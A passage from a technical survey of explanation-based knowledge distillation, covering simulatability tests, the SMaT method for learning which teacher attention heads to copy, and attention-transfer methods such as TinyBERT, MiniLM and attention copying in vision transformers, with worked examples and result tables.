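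But a language model can already do most of these tasks. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the *ConSim* experiments and found that explanations changed the predictions only slightly. As in the crowdworker study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, language models scored above 70 per cent when they were given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They must therefore have shared at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors without any information about it, presumably because the same texts mislead many readers.

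This also makes the crowdworkers' scores of 68 to 75 per cent harder to interpret. The study did not test people who had seen none of the teacher's answers, and they might have scored about as well. The scores therefore may not show that the crowdworkers learned anything about the teacher.

*ConSim* replaces class names with labels such as "Class_1" to stop the language model from relying on what it already knows. Poché and colleagues found that this creates another form of leakage. They added a baseline whose "explanation" for an answer was just the real name of the class, such as "surgeon". It outscored every real method, even though it reveals only what each label means and nothing about how the classifier works. Hiding explanations at test time therefore isn't enough if the training examples can reveal a code the student needs. Their language models had at most 15 billion parameters and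 didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two approaches directly. They asked three language models questions about Wikipedia passages and collected explanations of the answers. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. They also trained smaller students on the models' answers and explanations and tested them without explanations, following Pruthi and colleagues. The gains in exact matches were (in percentage points):

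| Explanation and model | Judge sees explanation | Student trains on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence, Llama | 16.9 | −1.0 |
| Most important sentence, Mistral | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Most important sentence, Qwen | 14.7 | 0.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, Llama | 24.0 | 15.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, Mistral | 18.4 | 3.3 |

Highlighted sentences helped the judge considerably but didn't help the students. Hong and Roth take this to mean that one test measures whether an explanation is useful in the moment and the other measures whether it can teach. A simpler reason may be that the prompts they print for the judge don't include the passage, so a highlighted sentence gives the judge part of a text it otherwise can't see. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised the judge's score by 4.5 points for Llama. The students already had the whole passage. They also learned to write the sentences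 out rather than attend to them, so their results don't directly show what attention regularisation would have done.

The reasoning helped the judge in both tests, but most of the gain wasn't specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. When Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another's answers, 79 to 98 per cent of the gain remained. Similarly, a student might improve just as much with a different teacher's highlights, in which case it has learned about the task and not about its own teacher.

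The result can also depend on which language model acts as the observer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour and tested whether five other models predicted that behaviour better when shown the explanations. The explanations helped weak observers and misled strong ones, because they were specific and confident but often wrong. A test with only one observer could have supported either conclusion.

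### What a sound test needs

A test of what highlights add should include:

- the same student trained on the same texts without highlights;
- random highlights of the same length, and trivial highlights that encode the answer;
- highlights from a different teacher on the same texts;
- separate results for the texts that the teacher gets wrong;
- several student designs, at least one of them unrelated to the teacher's, and several training set sizes;
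- several runs of every condition, controls included, with the spread between runs reported alongside the average.

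## Learning which attention heads to copy

Pruthi and colleagues rank existing attribution methods by how much they improve a student's simulation accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues use the same gain to build a new method, Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), which adjusts the teacher's explanations during training so that the student learns more from them. In education, scaffolding is the support a teacher gives a pupil during learning.

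A transformer has dozens of attention heads, and many may have little to do with the decision. The usual target averages all the heads, or all those in the last layer. SMaT instead learns a weight for each head, so it adjusts very few numbers. The teacher's parameters never change, since the aim is to explain the teacher as it is.

### Two nested optimisations

The inner optimisation trains the student on the teacher's answers and explanations, as in ordinary attention regularisation. The outer optimisation then tests the student on other examples without explanations, and changes the head weights in the direction that would have made the student's answers closer to the teacher's. In symbols:

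$$\theta^*(\phi_T),\ \phi_S^*(\phi_T)=\arg\min_{\theta,\,\phi_S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{inner}}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{expl}}(\theta,\phi_S,\phi_T)\big]$$

$$\phi_T^*=\arg\min_{\phi_T}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{outer}}\big[L_{\text{sim}}\big(\theta^*(\phi_T)\big)\big]$$

Here θ are the student's parameters, and φₜ and φₛ set the head weights of the teacher and the student. *L*(sim) measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's, *L*(expl) is the attention penalty, and "arg min" means the values that minimise the expression after it. The outer line uses a loss instead of simulation accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient.

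In the second line, φₜ appears only inside θ\*, so the teacher's head weights can lower the outer loss only by changing what the student learns.

Suppose a student has one adjustable attention score per word, which it uses in every text, and attends equally to both words of the training review "boring film". One teacher head attends mostly to "boring" and another mostly to "film", so weighting the heads equally gives a target of 0.5 for each word, which the student already matches. On the unseen review "boring plot", raising the student's score for "boring" by 0.1 would lower its loss by 0.01. If the step size and λ are both 1, a target of 0.6 for "boring" and 0.4 for "film" would produce this rise in one training step, because the pull on a score is the target minus the attention. The outer optimisation therefore increases the weight of the head that attends mostly to "boring".

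Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a student to completion after every small change in the head weights. Fernandes and colleagues take a single inner step each time and never reset the student. Each round has four stages:

1. The student takes a normal training step on the teacher's answers and current explanations.
2. From its new parameters, it takes a second, trial step of the same kind.
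3. The program measures the trial student's loss on the outer examples, without explanations, and works out how that loss depends on the teacher's head weights.
4. It updates the head weights and discards the trial step.

The third stage differentiates through a gradient step, which involves second derivatives. Modern software can handle this for one step, but doing it through a long training run would be intractable. But one step shows only the immediate effect of an explanation, so SMaT could undervalue a head whose target slows the student at first and helps it later.

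Fernandes and colleagues found that the trial step made training more stable. The trial step starts from the same parameters as the student's next real step, so the explainer learns from the student's current parameters rather than from a step the student has already taken.

The idea resembles the "pilot update" in *BERT Learns to Teach* (Zhou, Xu and McAuley, 2021). They copy the student, train the copy on a batch of examples and test it on a separate "quiz set". They use the result to update the teacher, then discard the copy and train the real student on the same batch. This changes the teacher's parameters, which is fine if the only goal is a better student. But *Tailoring Instructions to Student's Learning Levels Boosts Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that the teacher can get worse this way, because its only feedback comes from the student. Changing the teacher would be a bigger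 problem for an explanation method, since the model being explained would no longer be the original one.

### One weight for each head

SMaT builds the target from the teacher's attention scores before the softmax:

$$s^h_j=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}q^h_i\cdot k^h_j,\qquad t=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}w_h\,s^h\Big),\qquad w=\mathrm{sparsemax}(\phi_T)$$

For each head *h*, the first formula averages the scores that token *j* receives from all *L* positions in the text, so CLS has no special role. The second sums these averages, weighted by *w*ₕ, and turns the total into a distribution over tokens. The same kind of formula turns the student's attention into a distribution, using the student's own head weights, which are learned in the inner step. The penalty compares the two distributions using the KL divergence.

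Combining scores has a different effect from combining attention weights. Suppose one head spreads its attention over three words as 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and another as 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. Averaging the weights gives 0.455, 0.09 and 0.455. Averaging the scores and then applying softmax gives about 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, which is almost uniform. Selecting the right heads is therefore important, because an even mixture of dozens of them may also be close to uniform.

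Sparsemax makes that selection. Like softmax, it turns any list of numbers into weights that sum to 1, but it can set some of them to exactly zero. It finds the valid set of weights closest to the original numbers by subtracting the same amount from every number and replacing negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the results sum to 1. For 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, that amount is 0.15 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0. Softmax would give 0.38, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.14.

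All heads start with equal weights, so SMaT begins with the plain average. A head whose weight reaches zero gets no gradient and tends to stay at zero. In the experiments, only a small subset of heads kept any weight. Which layers these heads were in depended on the task, and the pattern for images was the opposite of the pattern for translations.

### Results on reviews, images and translations

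For film reviews, the teacher was a small version of ELECTRA, a transformer with 48 heads. The table gives the median simulation accuracy of five students on IMDb, in per cent:

| Explanation | 500 reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Mean of last layer's heads | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Mean of all heads | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| SMaT | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

With 500 reviews, SMaT scored 8.5 points higher than the mean of all heads and matched the score that the last layer's attention reached with 2,000 reviews. With 2,000 reviews, SMaT led the last layer by only 1.4 points. Learning the head weights was therefore most useful when the student had few examples.

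The students without explanations were unusually weak. Pruthi and colleagues' BERT student reached 91.5 per cent with 1,000 reviews and no highlights, compared with 83.4 per cent here. Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model and trained it by plain stochastic gradient descent, which often works poorly for transformers. Some of SMaT's gain may come from speeding up a student that was learning slowly, and the gain might be much smaller for a well-trained student.

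These results also don't show that the students learned much about this particular teacher. The teacher was right about 91 per cent of the time, so a student that made no mistakes would agree with it about that often. With 500 reviews, SMaT's student agreed with the teacher 91.5 per cent of the time, which requires almost no shared mistakes. With 2,000 reviews, it agreed 92.8 per cent of the time, which requires it to repeat at least a fifth of the teacher's mistakes.

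The other two tasks were classifying small photographs into the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 and predicting the scores that experts give to machine translations. For the score prediction task, Fernandes and colleagues measured agreement by the correlation between the student's and the teacher's scores.

| Explanation | Images: 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | Translations: 2,100 | 4,200 | 8,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
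| None | 81.2 | 84.0 | 85.2 | .746 | .772 | .789 |
| Mean of all heads | 82.5 | 84.8 | 85.9 | .812 | .819 | .847 |
| SMaT | 83.1 | 85.4 | 86.0 | .816 | .863 | .856 |

On images, SMaT beat the mean of all heads by only about 0.6 points at the two smaller sizes and by almost nothing at the largest.

On translations, SMaT clearly beat the mean of all heads only with 4,200 examples. With 8,400, gradient norm, a fixed score that needs no outer optimisation, did at least as well as SMaT, scoring .864 against .856. These figures come from the table published by Fernandes and colleagues, and are inconsistent with what the paper's text says about gradient norm. The difference is small compared with the variation between students, since the middle half of the SMaT results ran from .851 to .869.

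The translation task gives the best evidence that students learned about their teacher. The teacher's scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with the experts', so a student that reproduced the experts' scores perfectly would have the same correlation with the teacher. Better judgement of translations is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in students' correlation with the teacher from 0.772 to 0.863. Similar starting points and training data may explain some of the agreement, because the student's examples were a subset of the teacher's, but this was equally true of the students without explanations.

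### Agreement with human highlights

Fernandes and colleagues also compared the explanations with words that people had highlighted in film reviews. They measured agreement by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, which would be 0.5 by chance. SMaT scored 0.73, the mean of all heads 0.68, the mean of the last layer 0.61 and integrated gradients 0.53.

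The best single head scored 0.75, but finding it required human highlights, and picking the highest of 48 scores somewhat overstates how well that head would do on new reviews. SMaT came close using only the teacher's answers and attention. On translations, it scored 0.66 for words in the original sentence, compared with 0.67 for the best head, and 0.60 for words in the translation, compared with 0.66.

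For images, three volunteers ranked explanations by how closely they matched the volunteers' own reasons for a similar decision. SMaT ranked first and the mean of all heads second. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers but didn't know which method had produced each explanation.

### When softmax replaces sparsemax

SMaT's advantage disappears when softmax sets the head weights. Fernandes and colleagues tested this on 4,200 translations, where students without explanations scored .772. They also tried 1.5-entmax, which is between softmax and sparsemax, and leaving the head weights unnormalised:

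| Function for the head weights | Mean of all heads | SMaT |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | .819 | .863 |
| Softmax | .735 | .744 |
| 1.5-entmax | .715 | .716 |
| None | .778 | .800 |

With softmax, SMaT students did worse than students that had no explanations. The results with fixed, equal teacher head weights suggest why. Sparsemax and softmax both turn equal numbers into equal weights, so the student's target is the same, yet the score falls from .819 with sparsemax to .735 with softmax. The difference probably comes from the student's own head weights, which training still adjusts. With sparsemax, the student can match the target with a few heads and leave the rest free for other uses. By comparison, learning the teacher's head weights added .044 with sparsemax and only .009 with softmax.

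Softmax weights also respond less to changes in φ. When 144 heads have equal weights, as in the translation model at the start of training, a small change in φ moves the softmax weights 144 times less than the sparsemax weights. With the same step size, the softmax weights might hardly change during training, so sparsity may be less important than these results suggest. A fair comparison would tune the step size separately for each function.

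### Which examples the explainer learned from

In both the preprint and the published version, the paper's equations for the outer optimisation use the same symbol as the held-out test set for simulation accuracy. Read literally, the equations mean that SMaT would tune its explanations on the examples later used to measure its success.

This may just be loose notation. For IMDb, Fernandes and colleagues split the original test set into one part for training the student, one for development and one for testing. The documentation for their code, *learning scaffold*, describes a function that trains an explainer and takes a training set and a validation set, but no test set. This suggests that the outer step uses the validation set, but it isn't conclusive, because programs also use validation sets to decide when to stop training. Zhou and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reserving a quiz set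 for the outer step and using a different set to choose the final model.

Even if SMaT did use the test set, this could hardly explain its results on reviews. The outer optimisation adjusts only 48 numbers, which apply to every review, so it has little capacity to memorise individual answers.

But SMaT has an advantage with either split, because its outer examples also come with the teacher's answers. It therefore learned from more than the stated 500 reviews. The extra answers alone would probably not have helped much, since going from 500 to 2,000 reviews without explanations raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Still, a fairer test would add the outer examples to the training data of the students that don't use SMaT.

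### Optimising the measure

A student's gain is good evidence about an existing explanation because the explanation wasn't designed to produce that gain. SMaT optimises explanations to produce it, so high simulation accuracy shows that the optimisation worked but is much weaker evidence that the explanation describes the teacher.

SMaT avoids the crudest form of cheating, in which punctuation or very common words serve as a code for the answer, because its student receives no explanation at test time. The explainer also has too few parameters to learn a different signal for each review. A more flexible explainer could more easily do so, for instance by using the target to convey the teacher's confidence during training.

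More seriously, the outer loss rewards any target that helps the student, whether or not the teacher used it. Suppose the teacher in the earlier example, which relied on "two good actors", also has a head that attends to "dreadfully boring" without affecting its answer. If the teacher is usually right, the student may learn fastest from "dreadfully boring", and SMaT would then give that head more weight. The resulting explanation would also agree well with human highlights. The AUC of 0.73 is therefore evidence that SMaT's explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

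This doesn't matter if the only goal is a better student. *Can Language Models Teach?* applies the same idea to language models. Its teacher estimates how much an explanation would help a particular student and explains only where the expected benefit is greatest.

If the learned head weights are used to evaluate explanations, they need tests that played no part in choosing them. One test is to freeze the weights and train students of a different design, which would show whether the explanation helps students other than the one it was learned with. Another is to measure how often the student reproduces the teacher's mistakes. For tests that use language models as students, Poché and colleagues recommend including extra mistakes, so that scores depend more on the model being explained and less on general knowledge of the task. They found that describing a classifier's concept of "dentist"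 with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" led to the same average score, 0.712, as describing it with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Optimising such an insensitive measure would give little guidance on which explanation to choose.

SMaT's success with students doesn't show that its highlights would help a reader predict what the teacher will do. Hong and Roth found that, for explanations based on attribution scores, the students' gains correlated weakly or negatively with the judge's gains.

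## Copying whole attention maps

A highlight gives the student one distribution for each text. A teacher network with attention can supply one for every token in every head of every layer. For a 20-token text, a target for the CLS token contains 20 numbers, whereas BERT's full attention maps contain 12 × 12 × 20 × 20, or 57,600. Attention transfer means training the student to match these maps.

The teacher here must be a network, because no person could say how much "film" should attend to "was" in the third layer. The two networks must also be similar enough that each of the student's maps has a counterpart in the teacher. Much of the work on attention transfer tries to relax this requirement.

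### Networks without attention weights

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, transferred attention between convolutional networks, which have no attention weights. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers called activations that show how strongly the filter responds at each position. Zagoruyko and Komodakis assume that a large activation, whether positive or negative, marks a position that matters to the network. They therefore square the activations and add them up over the *C* channels:

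$$M=\sum_{c=1}^{C}A_c^2$$

Here *A*꜀ is one channel, and its value at each position is squared separately. The resulting map *M* has one number for each position.

Suppose a teacher and a student each have two channels on a 2 × 2 grid:

| Position | Teacher's activations | Sum of squares | Normalised | Student's activations | Sum of squares | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 2, 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
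| Top right | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bottom left | 1, −1 | 2 | 0.4 | −1, 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0, 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

To normalise a map, they divide it by its length, which is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5 for both networks. The two normalised maps differ by 0.6 at the top left and at the bottom right, so the distance between them is √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85. The training loss adds up such distances over the paired layers *j*:

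$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\left\|\frac{M_S^j}{\|M_S^j\|_2}-\frac{M_T^j}{\|M_T^j\|_2}\right\|_2$$

The coefficient β has the same role as λ in attention regularisation. Normalising removes differences in scale. If all the student's activations were ten times larger, its map would be a hundred times larger, but the normalised map would be the same. A normalised map has a length of 1 rather than a sum of 1, so it isn't a probability distribution, and the loss uses a distance instead of the KL divergence.

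The map records where the activations are strong but not which channels produced them. A student with few channels can therefore match the map of a teacher with many. It can also match the map exactly while detecting different features at those positions.

Differences in depth are easy to handle as well, because the networks consist of groups of layers and the grid keeps its size within a group. If the teacher is deeper than the student, Zagoruyko and Komodakis compare the maps only at the end of each group. If the grids still differ in size, one of them can be resized. Rahi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification*, resize the teacher's map to train a skin lesion classifier. Their teacher receives each photograph with the lesion's outline, while the student receives only the photograph and uses that map,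 among other signals, to learn where the lesion is.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared the maps with two alternatives: matching the full activations, and matching the teacher's soft targets. The table gives the student's error in per cent, as the median of five runs, with the number of parameters in millions:

| Student and teacher | Student alone | Full activations | Maps | Soft targets | Maps and soft targets |
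|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, 0.2 and 1 | 9.38 | 9.05 | 8.93 | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| 16 layers, 0.2, and 16 layers, 0.7 | 8.77 | 8.51 | 7.93 | 7.41 | 7.51 |
| 16 layers, 0.2, and 40 layers, 0.6 | 8.77 | 8.62 | 8.25 | 8.39 | 8.01 |
| 16 layers, 0.7, and 40 layers, 2.2 | 6.31 | 6.24 | 5.85 | 6.08 | 5.71 |

Copying attention maps helped every student, but it worked better than soft targets only when the teacher had 40 layers. Adding maps to soft targets helped in three of the four cases. Copying full activations helped least, although the maps are computed from them and contain less information. A small student probably can't reproduce all of a larger network's features, but it can learn which positions to attend to.

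Matching a single map produced most of the gain. With the 16-layer teacher, matching the map of one group gave an error of 7.96 to 8.11 per cent, compared with 7.93 for all three groups. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, maps from a 34-layer teacher reduced an 18-layer student's error from 30.4 to 29.3 per cent, closing about a quarter of the gap to the teacher. Zagoruyko and Komodakis had not tuned the settings for ImageNet, so a better result may have been possible.

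Activation maps remain in use because they are simple. Hernandez and colleagues blend integrated gradients into the training images, and also tried adding a loss term that matches the student's activation map to the teacher's at a middle layer.

### Matching every head of a language model

A transformer computes attention weights, so there is no need to construct a map from activations. But each layer has several maps, and the student may have fewer layers, shorter vectors or a different number of heads than the teacher.

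*TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) trained a student with 4 layers and 14.5 million parameters from a BERT teacher with 12 layers and 109 million parameters. Layer *m* of the student learns from layer 3*m* of the teacher, so the student copies layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. Both networks have 12 heads in each layer, and each student head copies the teacher head with the same number. The order of heads is arbitrary, but this does no harm when the student learns its attention from the teacher from the start. The student's queries and keys have 26 entries and the teacher's have 64, but their attention maps are the same size because that depends only on the length of the text.

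Jiao and colleagues match the attention scores before the softmax, using squared error, because this made training faster and gave better results than matching the attention weights. One likely reason is that squared error on the weights gives only a weak training signal for tokens with little attention. But squared error on the scores also penalises differences that don't change the weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same attention weights as scores of 5, 4 and 3, but their mean squared difference is 9.

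The student also learned from the teacher's token vectors, word embeddings and answers. To measure what each of these and the attention scores contributed, Jiao and colleagues removed them one at a time. The average score on four language tests was 75.6 with everything included, 72.9 without the token vectors and 71.0 without the attention scores. More than half of the loss from removing the attention scores came from CoLA, a test in which the student judges whether sentences are grammatical. Its score on that test fell from 50.8 to 41.1.

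The choice of layers mattered about as much as the attention term. When the student copied the teacher's first four layers or its last four, the average score was only about 71. Jiao and colleagues found no general rule for choosing layers and left the problem of adapting the choice to each task for later work.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLM*, avoided the choice by matching only the last layer of each network, which exists whatever their depths. They use the KL divergence between the attention weights of corresponding heads, averaged over all heads and all tokens. They also match a second map, the value relations:

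$$\mathrm{VR}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{VV^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The rows of *V* are one head's value vectors, and *d* is their length. Each row of the result shows how similar one token's value vector is to every token's. The student's value vectors may have 32 entries and the teacher's 64, which rules out subtracting one from the other. But both networks have a 20 × 20 map of value relations for a 20-token text.

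The penalty in attention regularisation gives no gradient to the last layer's value matrix, but the extra term on value relations trains that matrix directly. For a student with 6 layers and vectors of length 384, removing the term lowered the score on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, from 72.4 to 71.0. Scores on two other tests fell by 1.3 and 1.1 points.

Matching only the last layer also worked better than matching layer by layer, by an average of 0.6 points for six-layer students and 1.1 points for three-layer students. Wang and colleagues report that a larger six-layer student ran twice as fast as BERT and kept more than 99 per cent of BERT's performance on SQuAD 2.0 and several other tests. The exception was CoLA, where the student scored 49.2 and BERT scored 58.9.

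All of these students had 12 heads, like their teacher. *LEAF* (2025), which covers models that represent a whole text as one vector, points out that the losses of *TinyBERT* and *MiniLM* require equal numbers of heads. *MiniLMv2* (2020) removes this restriction by cutting each network's vectors into a chosen number of "relation heads", which can be part of one attention head or combine parts of several. For example, a teacher with 16 heads of 64 entries has vectors of 1,024 entries, and a student with 12 heads of 32 entries has vectors of 384. Cutting both into 64 relation heads gives pieces of 16 and 6 entries, and each piece yields a map of the same size in both networks. Using more relation heads gave better students. However, neither network uses these maps when it processes a text, so a close match is weaker evidence of where the student attends.

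More recent methods often avoid the problem. Arib and colleagues use a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, so every map has a counterpart. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* averages the heads within each layer, so the number of heads doesn't matter.

### Copying and distilling in vision transformers

The students described so far learned from a teacher's maps along with other signals. Li and colleagues tested how useful the maps are alone. Their teacher was a vision transformer with 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, that had learned to reconstruct missing parts of images. It had never classified an image, so it had no class predictions for the student to copy. The student had the same design but started from random parameters, and they measured its accuracy on ImageNet.

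Two procedures transfer whole attention maps from teacher to student. In attention copying, the teacher computes its maps for an image and the student uses them in place of its own. The student learns everything else from the labels, including what information to collect from each position. The teacher must keep running after training, because the student needs its maps for every new image. In attention distillation, the student computes its own maps and is penalised during training when they differ from the teacher's, so it can run without the teacher afterwards.

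| Training | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0 |
| Copying the teacher's maps | 85.1 |
| Copying maps from the teacher after fine-tuning | 85.6 |
| Distilling the teacher's maps | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning the teacher itself | 85.7 |

Fine-tuning continues training the teacher, with all its parameters, on the labelled images. Distillation gave the same accuracy, although the student inherited none of those parameters. For this teacher and this task, copying where the teacher collects information was apparently as useful as starting with everything it had learned.

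Li and colleagues suggest that distillation beat copying because the student can depart from maps that don't suit the new task. Copying a fine-tuned teacher worked well, which supports this. But the comparison wasn't equal, since the distilled student trained for 200 epochs and the copying student for 100. The distillation result also used the best of three penalty weights.

To find out which parts of the maps matter, Li and colleagues averaged them in different ways before copying. Using the same maps for every image reduced accuracy from 85.1 to 79.7 per cent, which is below training from scratch. Giving every position in an image the same attention weights reduced it to 79.9 per cent, which shows how much a single distribution leaves out. A highlight has the same limitation, since it marks which parts of the input matter but not which other parts should use them. Forcing every position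 to attend to the highlighted regions in every layer would probably do serious harm. A penalty on the last layer's CLS attention avoids this because it doesn't constrain the other positions.

Copying more layers always helped, and later layers were more useful than early ones. Copying only the last 15 layers gave nearly the full benefit, as did copying 12 of the 16 heads in each layer. Li and colleagues also tried copying only the queries, leaving the student to learn its own keys. This gave 85.6 per cent, slightly better than copying the maps, but distilling the queries gave only 81.3 per cent. They suspect that a student struggles to learn useful keys while its queries are still changing.

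Two networks can attend in nearly the same way and still compute different things from the positions they attend to. The students' internal vectors were no more similar to the fine-tuned teacher's than those of a network trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned teacher raised accuracy to 86.3 per cent, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

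The maps were less useful when the teacher had learned from different images than the student. When the teacher was pre-trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, fine-tuning it on ImageNet gave 85.2 per cent accuracy, while copying its maps gave 83.1, almost the same as training from scratch. On iNaturalist 2017, a set of plant and animal photographs, copying an ImageNet teacher's maps raised a student's accuracy from 49.7 to 69.3 per cent, about three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning, which reached 75.9.

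Not all teachers have maps worth copying. Maps from an untrained network reduced accuracy to 72.7 per cent with copying and 76.3 per cent with distillation. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* that transfer also fails for 4 of 11 families of trained teachers.

### One coefficient, different students

The student can also affect whether maps help. Balachandran and Prashant (2026) tested this in *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, a small study that began as a university course project. They used the activation maps of Zagoruyko and Komodakis on CIFAR-100, with a teacher that was 78.5 per cent accurate. The students were five residual networks of different sizes and MobileNetV2, a small network with a different kind of building block.

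Every student learned from the labels and the teacher's soft targets. For each of three random seeds, Balachandran and Prashant trained each student once with the map term and once without it. Pairing the runs by seed removes some of the random variation that would otherwise hide a small effect.

Matching maps reduced the accuracy of the residual networks by 0.25 points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.43 to −0.07. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 15 pairs. MobileNetV2 gained 0.62 points on average and improved with all three seeds.

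When Balachandran and Prashant tested more sizes and seeds, the relation between student size and gain was weak and could easily have been chance (*r* = 0.31, *p* = 0.27). Their first runs, with one seed, had seemed to show that small students lacked the capacity for the extra task, because the smallest residual network lost 0.34 points while the largest was unchanged and MobileNetV2 gained 0.65. The difference between MobileNetV2 and the residual networks remained in the later runs, but MobileNetV2 was the only student of another design, so they don't claim that the design caused the difference. They treat their statistical tests as exploratory.

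The strength of the map term could be another cause. They set β to 1,000 for every student, following earlier code, but the same β can push different students by different amounts. To measure this, they calculated the value of β at which the two parts of the loss have equally long gradients:

$$\beta^*=\frac{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{KD}}\|_2}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{map}}\|_2}$$

Here θ are the student's parameters, *L*(KD) is the loss from the labels and soft targets, and *L*(map) is the map term before multiplication by β. Both gradients are calculated on the first batch of training images. A student trained with β = β\* is at gradient parity, meaning that the gradients of *L*(KD) and the weighted map term initially have the same size, though not necessarily the same direction.

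For the smallest residual network, β\* was about 85, so a coefficient of 1,000 made the map term's gradient 11.8 times as long as the gradient of the rest of the loss. For MobileNetV2, the ratio was less than half that, at 5.2.

This doesn't fully explain why one student gained and the other lost. The largest residual network had a factor of 6.8, close to that of MobileNetV2, but still lost 0.24 points on average. Lowering β to 10 for the smallest network removed the loss but produced no clear gain, with an average change of +0.07 points over three seeds. Raising it to 10,000 caused a loss of 6.8 points in a single run. Gradient parity is useful for comparing how strongly the term acts on different students, but it doesn't identify the best coefficient.

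The schedule for β may matter too. Zagoruyko and Komodakis gradually lowered β when they combined maps with soft targets. Balachandran and Prashant apparently kept it constant, and the map term's share of the residual networks' loss grew from about 18 per cent to between 25 and 48 per cent, because the rest of the loss shrank faster. This may partly explain why adding maps to soft targets usually helped in the earlier study and hurt the residual networks in the later one. It can't be the only reason, because students with similar final shares had different results.

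The map term brought the student's map closer to the teacher's on all 2,025 images that every compared model classified correctly. On a selection of test images, it reduced the difference between the two maps about thirtyfold, but Balachandran and Prashant chose only images on which the difference had fallen by at least 85 per cent, so a reduction of that size isn't typical. Despite the closer maps, the largest residual network was slightly less accurate with the map term than without it.

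### The cost of full maps

For one image, the teacher model used by Li and colleagues produces 24 × 16 × 197 × 197 attention weights, or about 15 million, which take up 30 megabytes at two bytes each. Storing these maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 38 terabytes, and they would be of little use if training crops or recolours the images differently each time. A program can recompute the maps from stored queries and keys, but these still amount to 9.7 million numbers per image.

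The alternative is to run the teacher alongside the student and discard each map after use. Li and colleagues found that this used 11.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 9.4 for fine-tuning, and took 1.23 seconds per training step, compared with 0.93. Any method that runs a teacher during training needs similar extra memory and time.

Long texts are a bigger problem, because the size of a map grows with the square of the text's length. A language model with 32 layers of 32 heads that reads 8,192 tokens has about 69 billion attention weights, which would fill 137 gigabytes at two bytes each. About half of the weights are zero in a left-to-right model, but storing the rest would still take more memory than most graphics processors have.

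Language models normally use fast attention programs such as FlashAttention, which never produce the full attention map. These programs process the queries and keys in small blocks, add each block's contribution to the output, and discard the attention weights. Because a loss on the maps needs those weights, the researcher has to use a slower program for the layers being matched or compute their maps a second time.

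A target for a single token takes much less computation. For the last token of that text, a program only has to compare one query with all the keys, which gives 8,192 weights per head instead of 67 million.

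## When the attention matches and the student does no better

An attention weight sets how much of a position's value vector goes into the output, but it does not affect what that vector contains. Two models can therefore give the same words the same attention weights and still reach opposite decisions.

Suppose a teacher and a student both read "not good" and put 0.5 of their attention on each word. For simplicity, each value vector is a single number, and a model answers "negative" if the weighted sum of these numbers is below zero.

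| | Value of "not" | Value of "good" | Weighted sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −2 | +1 | 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | negative |
| Student | −0.5 | +1 | 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = +0.25 | positive |

The divergence between the two sets of weights is zero, so the attention penalty and its gradient are also zero. Only the classification loss can correct the student, for instance by lowering the value of "not" below −1.

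The penalty can even make the student worse. With its current values, the student would get the right answer if it put more than two thirds of its attention on "not". For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2. The classification loss pushes the student towards such weights, but the penalty pulls it back to the teacher's 0.5 each. The teacher's weights help only if the student can learn values that work with those weights.

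In a real transformer, the values depend on everything the earlier layers have computed. That includes the output of their feed-forward blocks, small networks that process each token's vector separately after every attention step. A penalty on attention does not teach the student most of this computation.

### Teachers that make the student worse

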